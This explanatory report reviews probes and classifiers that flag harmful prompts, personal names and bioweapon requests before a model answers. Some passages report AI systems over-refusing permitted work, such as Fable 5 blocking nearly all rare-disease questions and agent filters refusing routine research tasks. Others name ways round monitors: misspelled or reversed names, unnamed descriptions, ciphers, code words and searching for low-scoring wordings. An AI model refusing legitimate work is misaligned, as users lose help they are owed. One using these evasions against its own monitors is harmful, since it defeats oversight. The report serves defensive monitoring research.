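All five classifiers behind the 0% results were trained on full answers. Llama Guard's 0.052 mostly reflects the loss of an input it relies on, since the other four scored far higher on the same prompts. Mishra and colleagues note that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but they did not train one. In the sweep, they also kept the threshold that suited full answers, which lowers F1 for short openings. The true gap between prompt and answer is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, but it can't be zero,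 because answers to the same prompt differ between models and between repeated runs.

They also did not run a monitor that stops answers as they appear. An answer's final length isn't known while it is being generated, so a live monitor cannot wait for exactly 30% of it. In a 400-word answer, 30% is 120 words, which the user may already have read unless the operator holds them back.

### ForeSight: a verdict after one token

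In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that tested first-layer probes) try to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful from activations recorded just after the model produces its first token. This is slightly later than a prompt probe, which reads activations before generation begins, but the difference is small in practice because an operator can easily hold back one token.

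ForeSight selects and combines entries from many layers in much the same way as SIREN, the detector that reads every layer. Its main addition is to group entries that rise and fall together across the training data and average each group. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced 39,284 numbers to 648.

Three judge models labelled the finished answers, and Wang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. That removed about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 13% of Qwen3-8B's, presumably the hardest ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, ForeSight's F1 was 73 for Llama and 77 for Qwen. The best text-based method, Qwen3Guard-8B, averaged 62 for Llama and 55 for Qwen, although it was given the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. A probe on Llama's last layer alone averaged 61.

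The comparison gives ForeSight an advantage because it was trained on labels made for this task, while Qwen3Guard and the other guard models were used without further training. The researchers trained one text classifier, RoBERTa, but gave it only the first ten tokens of the answer, without the prompt. They did not train one on the prompts with these labels, so it is unclear how much of ForeSight's lead comes from reading activations.

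Some of the Qwen results also rest on very few cases. On the HarmEval benchmark, Qwen3-8B gave only nine answers that all three judges called harmful. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. ForeSight's F1 of 83 would fit detecting that answer and raising one false alarm. Latent Guard, a rival method that also reads activations, had an F1 of 50. That would fit detecting the same answer with two false alarms and calculating F1 for the harmful class only, whereas ForeSight's F1 averages both classes. The Llama results are better evidence because Llama gave many more harmful answers.

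ForeSight did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four, it had an average F1 of 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen. Some of its false alarms came from sensitive prompts that got safe answers, which suggests that it partly classifies the prompt rather than the answer.

The classifier was also less accurate when given activations from just before the first token. But it was trained on activations from after the first token, so, as in the partial-answer sweep, the prompt-only score is not a fair measure of what the prompt contains.

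A small experiment provides better evidence that the first token matters. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had given harmful answers and sampled new first tokens, looking for one that ForeSight rated low-risk. They found one for 21 prompts, and 17 of the resulting answers were safe. They did not report how many answers would have become safe with new first tokens drawn at random, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well ForeSight predicts risk. It does show that a prompt that produced a harmful answer can also produce a safe one.

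### Prefix Probing: how the model would begin

An operator can also check how likely the model is to refuse without letting it write anything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, take a few typical openings, some that refuse and some that agree, and compute how probable the model finds each one after the prompt. The score is

s = (average log-probability of refusing openings) − (average log-probability of agreeing openings)

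where both averages are per token. Log-probabilities are negative, and closer to zero for likelier text. If refusals average −0.5 and agreements −2, the score is 1.5, and the operator flags the prompt if that exceeds the threshold. Because the model has already processed the prompt, the check adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds.

On five collections of prompts, Prefix Probing with Qwen2.5-72B averaged an F1 of 86.1, slightly above the 85.6 of the best dedicated guard models. With the weakest of eight models, it averaged 78.6. It beat a probe called HSF by 4 to 11 points on every model. A probe is therefore not the only way to classify prompts using the monitored model with little computation.

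These tests used prompt labels, however, and Prefix Probing would probably predict harmful answers poorly. Its score is highest when the model is about to refuse, and so when the answer will be safe. A jailbreak that gets the model to comply lowers the score. Consistent with this, on WildGuardTest, a collection aimed at jailbreaks, Prefix Probing had an F1 of 81 to 82 across the three models compared, while the strongest guard models scored 88 to 90.

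### What an early decision gains and loses

Blocking a harmful request before generation keeps the user from seeing a harmful answer and an agent from taking a harmful action. A check on the answer has to delay the text or withdraw it after the user has seen some of it, and Hu and colleagues point out that an agent may already have used a tool by then. Blocking early also saves computation, but this benefit is much smaller. In their replay of 150,454 real inputs, filters on both prompt and answer blocked only about 0.15%, so refusing all of those earlier would have saved very little.

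On their main benchmark, applying a filter to prompts was safer than applying the same filter to answers, but much less helpful to users. Filtering prompts let through harmful answers in 1.3% of conversations. Filtering answers let them through in 2.4%, because the filter failed to recognise 30 of the 46 harmful answers. But users got a useful answer in only 48% of conversations with prompt filtering, compared with 86% with answer filtering.

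Subject detection loses little by being done before generation, because whether a question concerns anthrax doesn't depend on which model answers or what it says. The main exception is an answer that brings in a subject the prompt never mentioned. A question about the worst laboratory accidents may lead to anthrax, and a question about who lives at an address may lead to a named person. A probe on the prompt will miss these subjects unless the model's activations already represent them. Flagging subjects early also need not make the model less helpful, because a flag is a reason to look more closely and seldom a reason to refuse.

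Intent is harder to detect, and the information lost by deciding before generation depends on the operator's aim. If the aim is to find people who seek dangerous help, the prompt label is the right one, because the answer adds little information about the sender's purpose. A refused request for a weapon is a harmless exchange, but the operator may still want to investigate the attempt.

It also seems fairly easy to predict from early layers how annotators will judge the intent behind a prompt. Hu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B to predict whether a request called for a refusal or a safe rewrite. Macro-F1 on held-out data was 88 at layer 6 of 36 and 90 at layer 18, but these scores may not show how well probes at either layer would handle unfamiliar requests. Anthropic likewise trained its bioweapons probes on labels that depend only on the request.

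If the aim is to stop the model from giving harmful help, a decision based on the prompt alone will block many requests that the model would have refused or answered safely. A cascade avoids most of these unnecessary blocks if the early flag only holds back the opening of the answer while a second classifier reads it. Harmless requests would then be briefly delayed instead of blocked.

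## Tests on names and personal data

A named person should be easy to detect before generation, since the name is usually in the prompt. Depending on its purpose, a detector may have to identify that a text contains a personal name, that it concerns a real person the model has information about, or that it concerns one individual on an operator's list. A filter that strips customers' details from messages only has to find names, while a safeguard for a stalking victim has to recognise one person and ignore everyone else with the same name.

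Several groups have tested probes that detect names and other personal data. The probes work fairly well, but fine-tuned text classifiers have usually matched or beaten them. The main evidence on detecting people familiar to the model comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that mark a name as familiar but don't indicate whose it is. The closest evidence on detecting specific people from a list comes from a study of whether activations separate different entities with the same name, but it did not test a monitor.

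### Labelling names token by token

Named entity recognition means marking every name in a text and giving its type, such as person, place or organisation. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) did this with probes, so that an operator could label names while a model was writing, with almost no loss of speed. Their system, EMBER, scored about the same on Llama 3.2 as on the older GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

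EMBER uses two probes, each a small neural network. The typing probe reads each token's activation at one layer and predicts what type of name, if any, the token belongs to. The span probe reads attention weights, which set how much information one token takes from each earlier token, and predicts where each name starts and ends.

EMBER needs both a typing probe and a span probe because the model processes text from left to right. For example, one benchmark's labelling rules count "New York Film Festival" as an event. The model computes the activation for "York" before it reaches "Film Festival", so the typing probe will label that token a place. By "Festival", the model has processed the whole name, and the probe can label it an event. But the activation for "York" doesn't change, so the typing probe alone would split one name between two types. The span probe identifies that the name runs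 from "New" to "Festival", and EMBER then gives every token in it the last token's label.

The span probe has a similar difficulty, since you can't tell from "New York" alone whether the name is finished. It did better when it could also use the token after the span. On validation data from CoNLL2003, a standard collection of news stories, the typing probe alone reached an F1 of 71% with GPT-2 XL, and the two probes together reached 90%.

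Joining the probes doesn't help when the decisive context comes after the name. In "Harry Potter is a book title", EMBER labelled "Harry Potter" as a person. In the next sentence, which gave the book's title as Harry Potter, EMBER correctly labelled the second mention as a work of art. The best fine-tuned text classifiers avoid this problem because they process text in both directions.

Those classifiers were well ahead of EMBER on every collection:

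| Texts | F1, EMBER with GPT-2 XL | F1, fine-tuned text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| News stories (CoNLL2003) | 85.1% | 94.6% |
| Mixed sources (OntoNotes 5) | 79.3% | 91.9% |
| Chemicals and diseases in biomedical texts (BC5CDR) | 75.1% | 91.9% |
| New and rare names in user-written texts (WNUT2017) | 35.4% | 60.5% |

With the larger GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, EMBER scored about 84% on the news stories. The scoring is somewhat stricter than a monitor needs, because a name counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type are right. A wrong boundary wouldn't matter for a monitor that only has to detect a name somewhere in the prompt. But users' prompts probably look more like the texts in the last row than like news stories.

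EMBER's main weakness was finding names. On the biomedical texts, it found them with an F1 of only 75.5%, but when it had the correct boundaries, it told chemicals from diseases with an F1 of 98.9%. This is mildly encouraging for probes that look for dangerous substances, since the activations clearly contained information about whether a name was a chemical or a disease.

In a small hand-labelled test, EMBER caught 79% of the names in the original texts but 65% of those in GPT-2 XL's continuations. Retraining the span probe on text the model had written raised the second figure to 72%. An operator who trains a name probe on prompts therefore can't assume it will work equally well on answers.

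### Finding names at shallower layers

EMBER cannot stop at an early layer because its span probe reads attention weights from every layer. Its typing probe worked best on the news stories at layers 43 to 75% of the way up, depending on the model. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) showed that finding names, the harder part for EMBER, doesn't require every layer. Its probe has about 274,000 parameters and reads only layer 6 of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B.

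ToMMeR scores every run of up to 25 tokens. It measures how well the tokens match one another by the cosine similarity of their activations after a learned transformation, then adds separate scores for the last token and the one after it. On 13 benchmarks not used in its training, it found 93% of the labelled names.

Only 23% of the runs of text that ToMMeR flagged were labelled as names, mostly because it detects any entity or concept, including "philosopher" and "oxidation process", while each benchmark labels just a few types. A judge model accepted more than 90% of its flags under the broader definition. But nearly every prompt contains an entity or concept, so a monitor for personal names would need another classifier to pick out the people. With an added classifier for entity types, ToMMeR reached an F1 of 80 to 87% on standard benchmarks, about the same as EMBER.

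The early-layer probe ToMMeR was also less reliable in Chinese, where it found only 41% of the labelled names, compared with 85 to 91% in Spanish, French and German. Morand and colleagues suspect the causes are Llama's focus on English and the way it splits Chinese into tokens.

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes for email addresses at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They collected about 42,000 texts, half of which contained an email address, and averaged the activations over each text. The probes classified 92.9% of held-out texts correctly at the first layer, 94.7% at the tenth of 26, and 91.5% at the last.

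This result favours very shallow probes, but it may overstate their accuracy because the held-out texts came from the same collection as the training texts, which tends to inflate early-layer scores. Frikha and colleagues had also labelled the texts with a regular expression, a pattern that matches the format of an address. That pattern therefore scores 100% by construction, while the best probe got about one text in twenty wrong. A text pattern is the obvious first choice for data with a fixed format, such as email addresses and many phone numbers, and a probe is more useful for names and postal addresses.

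The pooling method matters more than depth when the personal data fill a small part of a long text. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers inserted a document full of personal data into half of a set of long texts, then cut each text to 2,048 tokens. The probes read activations from Qwen3.5-9B. A small neural network that read one pooled activation per text was right 72% of the time, while a probe that could respond to individual positions was right on all 100 test texts. The perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases, because the inserted documents came from a different dataset and may have stood out for other reasons. But the pooled probe's poor result fits the earlier arithmetic on averaging.

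### The Rakuten filter

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from customers' messages to its AI agents before other companies' models processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the filter that the two companies built. The paper is the most detailed account of a name probe in commercial use, but it comes from the vendor and its client, who both have an interest in the filter's success.

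The filter uses Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar model. It cuts each message into overlapping pieces of up to 128 tokens and records every token's activation at layer 12 of 32. A probe then labels each token as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address, or none of these.

Rakuten did not want to train the filter on real customers' details, so a language model wrote the training messages in English and Japanese. Goodfire tested the probes on three sets of messages: synthetic ones like the training data, a mixture that included synthetic messages made to resemble real traffic, and real messages from Rakuten's customers. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data.

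The tests mainly compared probes on raw activations with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Goodfire's SAE turned each activation into 32,768 features. Both kinds of probe learned from the same synthetic messages, but the SAE probes lost much less recall on real messages. Attention probes did better on them than the simpler raw-activation probes, but not as well as the best SAE probes.

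This result surprised Goodfire because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. In one of them, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect even on these jailbreaks. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the jailbreaks.

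The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Goodfire's probes labelled single tokens, while the DeepMind probes classified intent. Much of Rakuten's data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and Goodfire's SAE probes did not beat raw-activation probes on English alone. Goodfire also suspects that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than those in earlier studies. The Rakuten result is therefore not good evidence that SAE features make probes more robust in general. It makes sense for an operator to try both kinds of probe on real traffic, particularly if that traffic is multilingual.

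Goodfire also compared its best probe with prompting Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. The probe had an F1 of 96%, and the prompted model had 51%. Goodfire doesn't specify in the text which of the three test sets produced these figures, so the 96% may not hold for real customers' messages. The gap also doesn't show that activations are better than text, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples.

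For a fairer comparison, Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than the sidecar model, on the same synthetic messages as the SAE probes. DeBERTa matched the probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half the tokens was enough. The looser measure is arguably more relevant for a monitor, which has to detect personal data but need not mark its exact boundaries. Exact boundaries matter more for a filter that deletes the data. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a marketing customer story, nonetheless credits the deployed filter with "best-in-class recall".

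Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway. Goodfire argues that they are more flexible than a fine-tuned classifier, which needs more training or a second model to cover a new kind of data. Once a sidecar model is running, an operator can add a probe without retraining or risking the existing ones. The probes also cost far less than asking a large model to judge each message. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a probe, but they don't make it more accurate than a small classifier trained for a single task.

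### Recognising one listed person

None of these tests required a probe to distinguish one person from another. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) comes closer by examining whether a model's activations separate different entities that share a name and group different mentions of the same entity. Linear probes on early layers separated the entities well using only 20 numbers derived from each activation.

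That suggests a person-specific probe is possible for people the model has learned about, perhaps even at a shallow layer. But sorting a fixed set of entities is much easier than detecting prompts about one person among prompts about everyone else, which would require an extremely low false positive rate. If an operator trains probes for 1,000 people and each probe wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless prompts, together they flag 10% of harmless traffic, assuming they make their mistakes on different prompts.

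If a model learned nothing about a private individual in training, its activations can represent only the person's name and whatever the prompt says about them. A probe for that person would mostly recognise a sequence of tokens, which a text filter can do more simply and exactly.

ChatGPT appeared to have such a text filter in late 2024. *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* (2024), a New York Times article that Deccan Herald republished, reports that requests to say "David Mayer" produced error messages or refusals. So did "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain", "David Faber" and "Brian Hood". OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection. The company fixed that error within days, but the other names stayed blocked.

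OpenAI did not explain why those names were on the list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had objected after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block on Hood's name in 2023, about a month after he threatened to sue for defamation. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had not asked for his name to be excluded.

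The filter could not distinguish between people with the same name. Several people are called David Mayer, and users guessed that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking fortune. Another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already had transactions frozen by banks and been unable to travel as planned because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block had anything to do with the professor.

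A probe could in principle do better here, because the activations may reflect whether a prompt is about theatre or terrorism. But the "Harry Potter" problem applies again if the clue comes after the name. In "David Mayer, the theatre historian", the activation at "Mayer" cannot reflect the profession, so the probe has to read later tokens as well. If a prompt contains only the name, a probe has no more information about the person than a text filter does, and can at best reflect which David Mayer the model treats as most likely.

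Misspellings easily got past the filter. In *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, Felton (2024) tried "David Meyer" and other variants, and ChatGPT repeated them. It also accepted "David de Rothschild". A probe might catch some misspellings, since the unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found was active on "Michael Joordan". But the model treated that name as unfamiliar, not as a variant of Michael Jordan's. "Meyer" is harder still to catch because it is a common surname, and a probe that flags both spellings will also flag many people called David Meyer.

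Users can also identify someone without giving a name. "The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of bribery" identifies Hood as clearly as his name does. A keyword list applied to the prompt will miss this description, and a probe could catch it only at a layer where the model has already connected it with Hood.

An output check has an advantage in such cases because the answer may contain the name even if the prompt does not. 404 Media found that ChatGPT still failed when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt contained the forbidden name only in reverse, so the filter presumably reacted to what the model was about to write. However, an answer that describes Hood's career without naming him would pass the same filter.

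Given these results, combining several checks is probably more practical than training a separate probe for every listed person. A single probe could find personal names in each prompt, a text comparison that allows for spelling errors could check them against the list, and a larger model could decide whether a match is the right person. This cascade would need no new training when the operator adds someone to the list. It would still miss people the prompt describes but doesn't name, so the operator would need to check the answer too.

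## Held-out test sets: pathogens and chemical weapons

A language model has usually learned far more about anthrax or sarin than about a private individual, so a probe should have more information to use when the sensitive subject is a pathogen or a chemical weapon. But doctors, students and researchers use the same words as someone who wants to build a weapon, so most published tests measure intent detection.

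On held-out test sets about pathogens and chemical weapons, good probes roughly match small text classifiers. The probes separate weapons requests from everyday chat much better than they separate harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry, which suggests that they partly detect the subject rather than harm.

### Anthropic's test on prompts alone

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues tested detectors that read only the prompt, so their results apply directly to pre-generation readings. Claude 3.5 models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. Besides bioweapons, the restricted content included teaching the model new ciphers, presumably because an attacker could use them to hide a request. The researchers disguised examples by translating or encoding them,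 wrapping them in jailbreak templates, or adding a made-up start to the model's answer.

The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, disguised in various ways, only some of which had appeared in training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people who had tried to break an earlier set of safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues kept only the red-teamers' prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a real model, as judged by an output classifier.

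The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a collection with many edge cases that sound harmful but aren't. The researchers expected more false alarms on it than in ordinary use. OR-Bench is a good check for whether a detector overreacts to alarming language. But it does not focus on biological or chemical weapons, so a detector that flagged every mention of a pathogen, even in harmless virology questions, could still do well on it.

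### Three ways to score a prompt

The study compared a mean probe, a moving-average probe and a suffix probe, all linear. The first two learn their weights in exactly the same way, from one averaged activation per prompt, and differ only when they score a new prompt. The moving-average probe then updates its running score after each token:

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of the latest token and the running score m starts from zero.

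The suffix probe relies on a question that the researchers append to the prompt. The appended text includes a warning that harmful biological content may be disguised with code words, such as "cake recipe" for "anthrax", and an instruction to flag only clearly suspicious material. It ends partway through the model's supposed reply, with the words "The dialog was", so the probe reads the model's activations just as the model is about to give a verdict.

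Averaging can rank a harmless prompt above a dangerous one. Suppose a prompt has 195 harmless tokens, each with w·h + b = −3, followed by a dangerous phrase of five tokens, each with w·h + b = 2. The average is (195 × −3 + 5 × 2) / 200 = −2.875, so the mean probe's score is about 0.05. A harmless biology question in which every token gets −2 has a mean score of about 0.12, so any threshold low enough to flag the dangerous prompt also flags the harmless question.

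The moving-average probe gets the order right. A token at −3 scores 0.05 and a token at 2 scores 0.88. The running score settles at 0.05 over the harmless tokens, then climbs to 0.46, 0.67, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85 over the five dangerous ones. It never exceeds 0.12 for the biology question.

### How the detectors ranked

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with text classifiers of five sizes, all fine-tuned on the same prompts. They also retrained only the final layer of the full-size model, so the rest of its computation can still be used to answer the user. The results below are ranked roughly from best to worst by log-space AUROC. Percentages give a text classifier's computation as a share of the main model's.

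| Place | Detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full-size text classifier |
| 2 | One retrained final layer, about level with the 25% text classifier |
| 3 | 9% text classifier |
| 4 | Moving-average probe and suffix probe, about level |
| 5 | 2% text classifier |
| 6 | 0.6% text classifier |
| 7 | Mean probe |

The mean and moving-average probes learn in the same way, so the difference in pooling explains why the mean probe came last and the moving-average probe came fourth. An operator who tried only the mean probe would have concluded that probes cannot compete with even a tiny text classifier.

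Retraining more of the model brought no clear benefit. Versions with 2, 4, 8 or 16 retrained layers performed slightly worse than the full-size classifier, and the differences among them were within the normal variation between runs.

The single retrained layer also did much better on the test set than its results on familiar prompts suggested. Its loss on data like the training set was similar to that of much smaller classifiers, but it beat them on the test set. The researchers explain that a large model's activations help a detector generalise in ways that familiar data don't show. Familiar prompts were similarly misleading in the layer experiments.

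The comparison may somewhat understate how well small text classifiers can perform. Cunningham and colleagues note that more training data, or distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), could improve them. A specialised small classifier might then outperform the probes.

The probes also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size classifier run on whatever they flagged. At some settings, the pair did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. The two detectors made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections.

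The researchers acknowledge that nobody attacked these detectors directly, which seriously limits all of these results. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which ran on Claude 3 Sonnet models. Someone who knew about a probe could search for wordings that keep its score low. Probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers against such an attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is already manipulating. The ranking therefore applies to attackers who aren't trying to evade the probe.

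### Why probes react to scientific terms

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines why probes for weapons requests also flag harmless expert discussion. Its probes read every layer and the whole exchange, following the answer token by token as the model generates it. The results therefore don't show how well an early-layer or prompt-only probe would perform, but the words that caused the false alarms are just as likely to occur in a prompt.

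The training labels apply to whole exchanges and don't mark which of about 3,000 tokens made an exchange harmful, so the training procedure has to divide the credit among them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the study behind Anthropic's production system, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens at a time and gave the highest-scoring windows most of the weight. The weight grows exponentially with the score, so a window that scores 5 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores 0. If a pathogen's name occurs in many harmful examples, the probe can easily fit the labels by giving that name a high score.

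Adding harmless examples to the training data does not fully solve this. As He and colleagues point out, that earlier probe still raised false alarms even though its training data already included a lot of harmless science. They therefore changed the training procedure in two ways.

The first change is top-K pooling, which replaces the exponential weights:

1. For each token, compute z_t = w·h_t + b, where h_t joins the token's activations from all layers.
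2. Average the latest 16 values, z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.
3. Find the K windows with the highest averages and take their mean, z = (1/K) Σ z̄_t. The study used K = 8.
4. Compare σ(z) with the label and adjust the weights as usual.

Suppose every token in a text scores −2 except one pathogen name, which scores 8. Each 16-token window containing the name averages (8 − 15 × 2) / 16 = −1.375, and σ(−1.375) is 0.20. A passage of 23 tokens that each score 3 fills eight windows, so z is 3 and σ(z) is 0.95.

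He and colleagues describe top-K pooling as requiring several windows to support a verdict jointly, but the formula lets the windows overlap. The single name in the example appears in 16 consecutive windows with equally high scores, so the average of the top eight is no lower than the highest score. The 16-token averaging, which the older method also used, is instead what dilutes an isolated word. Top-K pooling still improved the results considerably, perhaps because it spreads the training signal over more of the text. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen.

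The second change penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. It uses weights p_t = σ(z̄_t/2), which give high-scoring windows more influence, and a weighted mean μ:

μ = Σ p_t z̄_t / Σ p_t

V = Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss for each harmless exchange. Three windows at −2, −2 and 4 have a V of about 8.5, while three windows at 0, with the same plain average, have a V of zero. The penalty therefore trains the probe to avoid making one phrase stand out in a harmless text. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well made results worse, because most of a harmful exchange is ordinary text and the dangerous part ought to stand out.

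The probe keeps a moving average of the window scores as the text arrives. Here a slow average worked best, with each new window given a weight of 0.1, whereas the 2025 study used 0.5. The slower average suits long exchanges in which evidence builds up, but it would respond less to one short dangerous phrase.

### Results depend on the harmless texts

On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the new training method raised AUROC only from 97.40% to 98.21%. At a 1% false positive rate, He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain over the older method in the share of harmful exchanges caught. They probably mean percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15. Top-K pooling accounts for about 13.5 of those 16.8 points and the variance penalty for the rest.

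The 82.15 is the average of the new probe's scores on two very different tests. The first combined about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT, and the probe scored 96.0. The second, Bio-Conv, consisted entirely of biology conversations, some of which broke Anthropic's rules, and the probe scored 68.3. A probe of the kind Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini fell much further, from 93.4 on the first test to 19.6 on Bio-Conv, where random guessing would score about 2.

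Bio-Conv also had different harmful examples, so its harmless biology may not explain the entire drop. The chemistry tests are cleaner because the 895 attacks stayed the same and only the harmless texts changed. These are the new probe's log-space AUROC scores, in percent:

| Harmless texts | Number | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 626 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
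| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 685 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 87.7 |
| Users' chats on other subjects | 974 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 546 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| Chemistry reasoning problems (Ether0) | 325 | 78.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Users' chats about chemistry | 895 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Both sets of users' chats come from WildChat, and the scores were 12 to 20 points lower when the chats were about chemistry. But subject alone doesn't determine the score, since the MMLU questions are also about science and the probe almost never confused them with attacks, possibly because exam questions look so different from what attackers write. A developer who used exam questions as hard negatives would greatly underestimate how often the probe mistakes working chemists' chats for attacks.

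He and colleagues also built a test for sensitive words. They took 64 terms connected with biological harm, such as the names of dangerous agents and toxins, and had a model write prompts that used each term innocently, for example in a crossword clue, a typo correction, a code comment or a question about a word's origin. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept the 448 it rated clearly innocent.

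Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the older one by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, and came second overall on both. A fine-tuned text classifier lost about as much accuracy as the probes, so reading text instead of activations did not prevent the drop.

The older probe flagged a novelist who wanted believable names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola", but the new one didn't. Most of the probes flagged players who wanted advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. Those conversations are harder to classify because they are entirely about infecting people, rather than containing one stray word. Long professional discussions pose the same difficulty, since a virologist who talks about work for an hour produces many high-scoring windows, and He et al. acknowledge that their method still does worse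 on such discussions.

### How the probe compared with text classifiers

On the biology tests, the new Llama probe scored 82.2, almost equal to the 82.4 of a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model. The probe scored ten points higher than the classifier on chemistry and 7.5 points lower on the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. The classifier went through its training data only once, while the probe had up to 10 or 20 passes, so more training might have improved the classifier.

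Performance also depended on which of the model's internal values the probe read. Most probes read a running total, to which each layer adds the outputs of its attention step and the step after it. He et al. found that a probe can perform better by reading the output of just one of these steps. In chemistry, probes that read the second step's output scored 7 to 12 points higher than those that read the running total, on all three models. In biology, the gain was smaller and the best source varied by model. Developers can easily try different sources.

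The probes also did better when the monitored model was larger. Log-space AUROC on chemistry rose from 76.2 with Qwen3 8B to 79.0 with Qwen3 14B and 80.5 with Qwen3 32B. A small sidecar model would presumably lose some of that accuracy.

The researchers also tested encoded requests. When Llama could not read a cipher, probes on its activations were little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 57 to 67%. After they fine-tuned the model to read each cipher, the same probes reached 96 to 99% without retraining. A probe can thus detect an encoded weapons request if the model can read the cipher. If the model can't read it, it also can't help much with the request, although the operator will miss the attempt.

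### Blocked biology in deployed models

Deployed systems also raise false alarms on scientific content, whether or not they use probes. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA and 99.4% of the questions in RareBench, where the task is to name rare diseases that fit a patient's symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of either set.

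On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45% of the answered ones. Every RareBench refusal was an empty response, which suggests that the requests were blocked before generation. Rewriting the RareBench prompt in more neutral terms stopped only 9% of the refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause of the refusals from outside the system.

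A likely cause emerged in August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier was in effect a subject detector. Given how much damage a biological weapon could do, Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that it could release the model sooner.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify which harmless uses are exempt, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. But it still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The new classifier therefore still works partly by subject, but covers fewer subjects.

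Other companies' filters make similar errors. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task was to produce an unnamed protein, which the sequence in an attached file identified as a toxin.

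Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked the task before the model could reason about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

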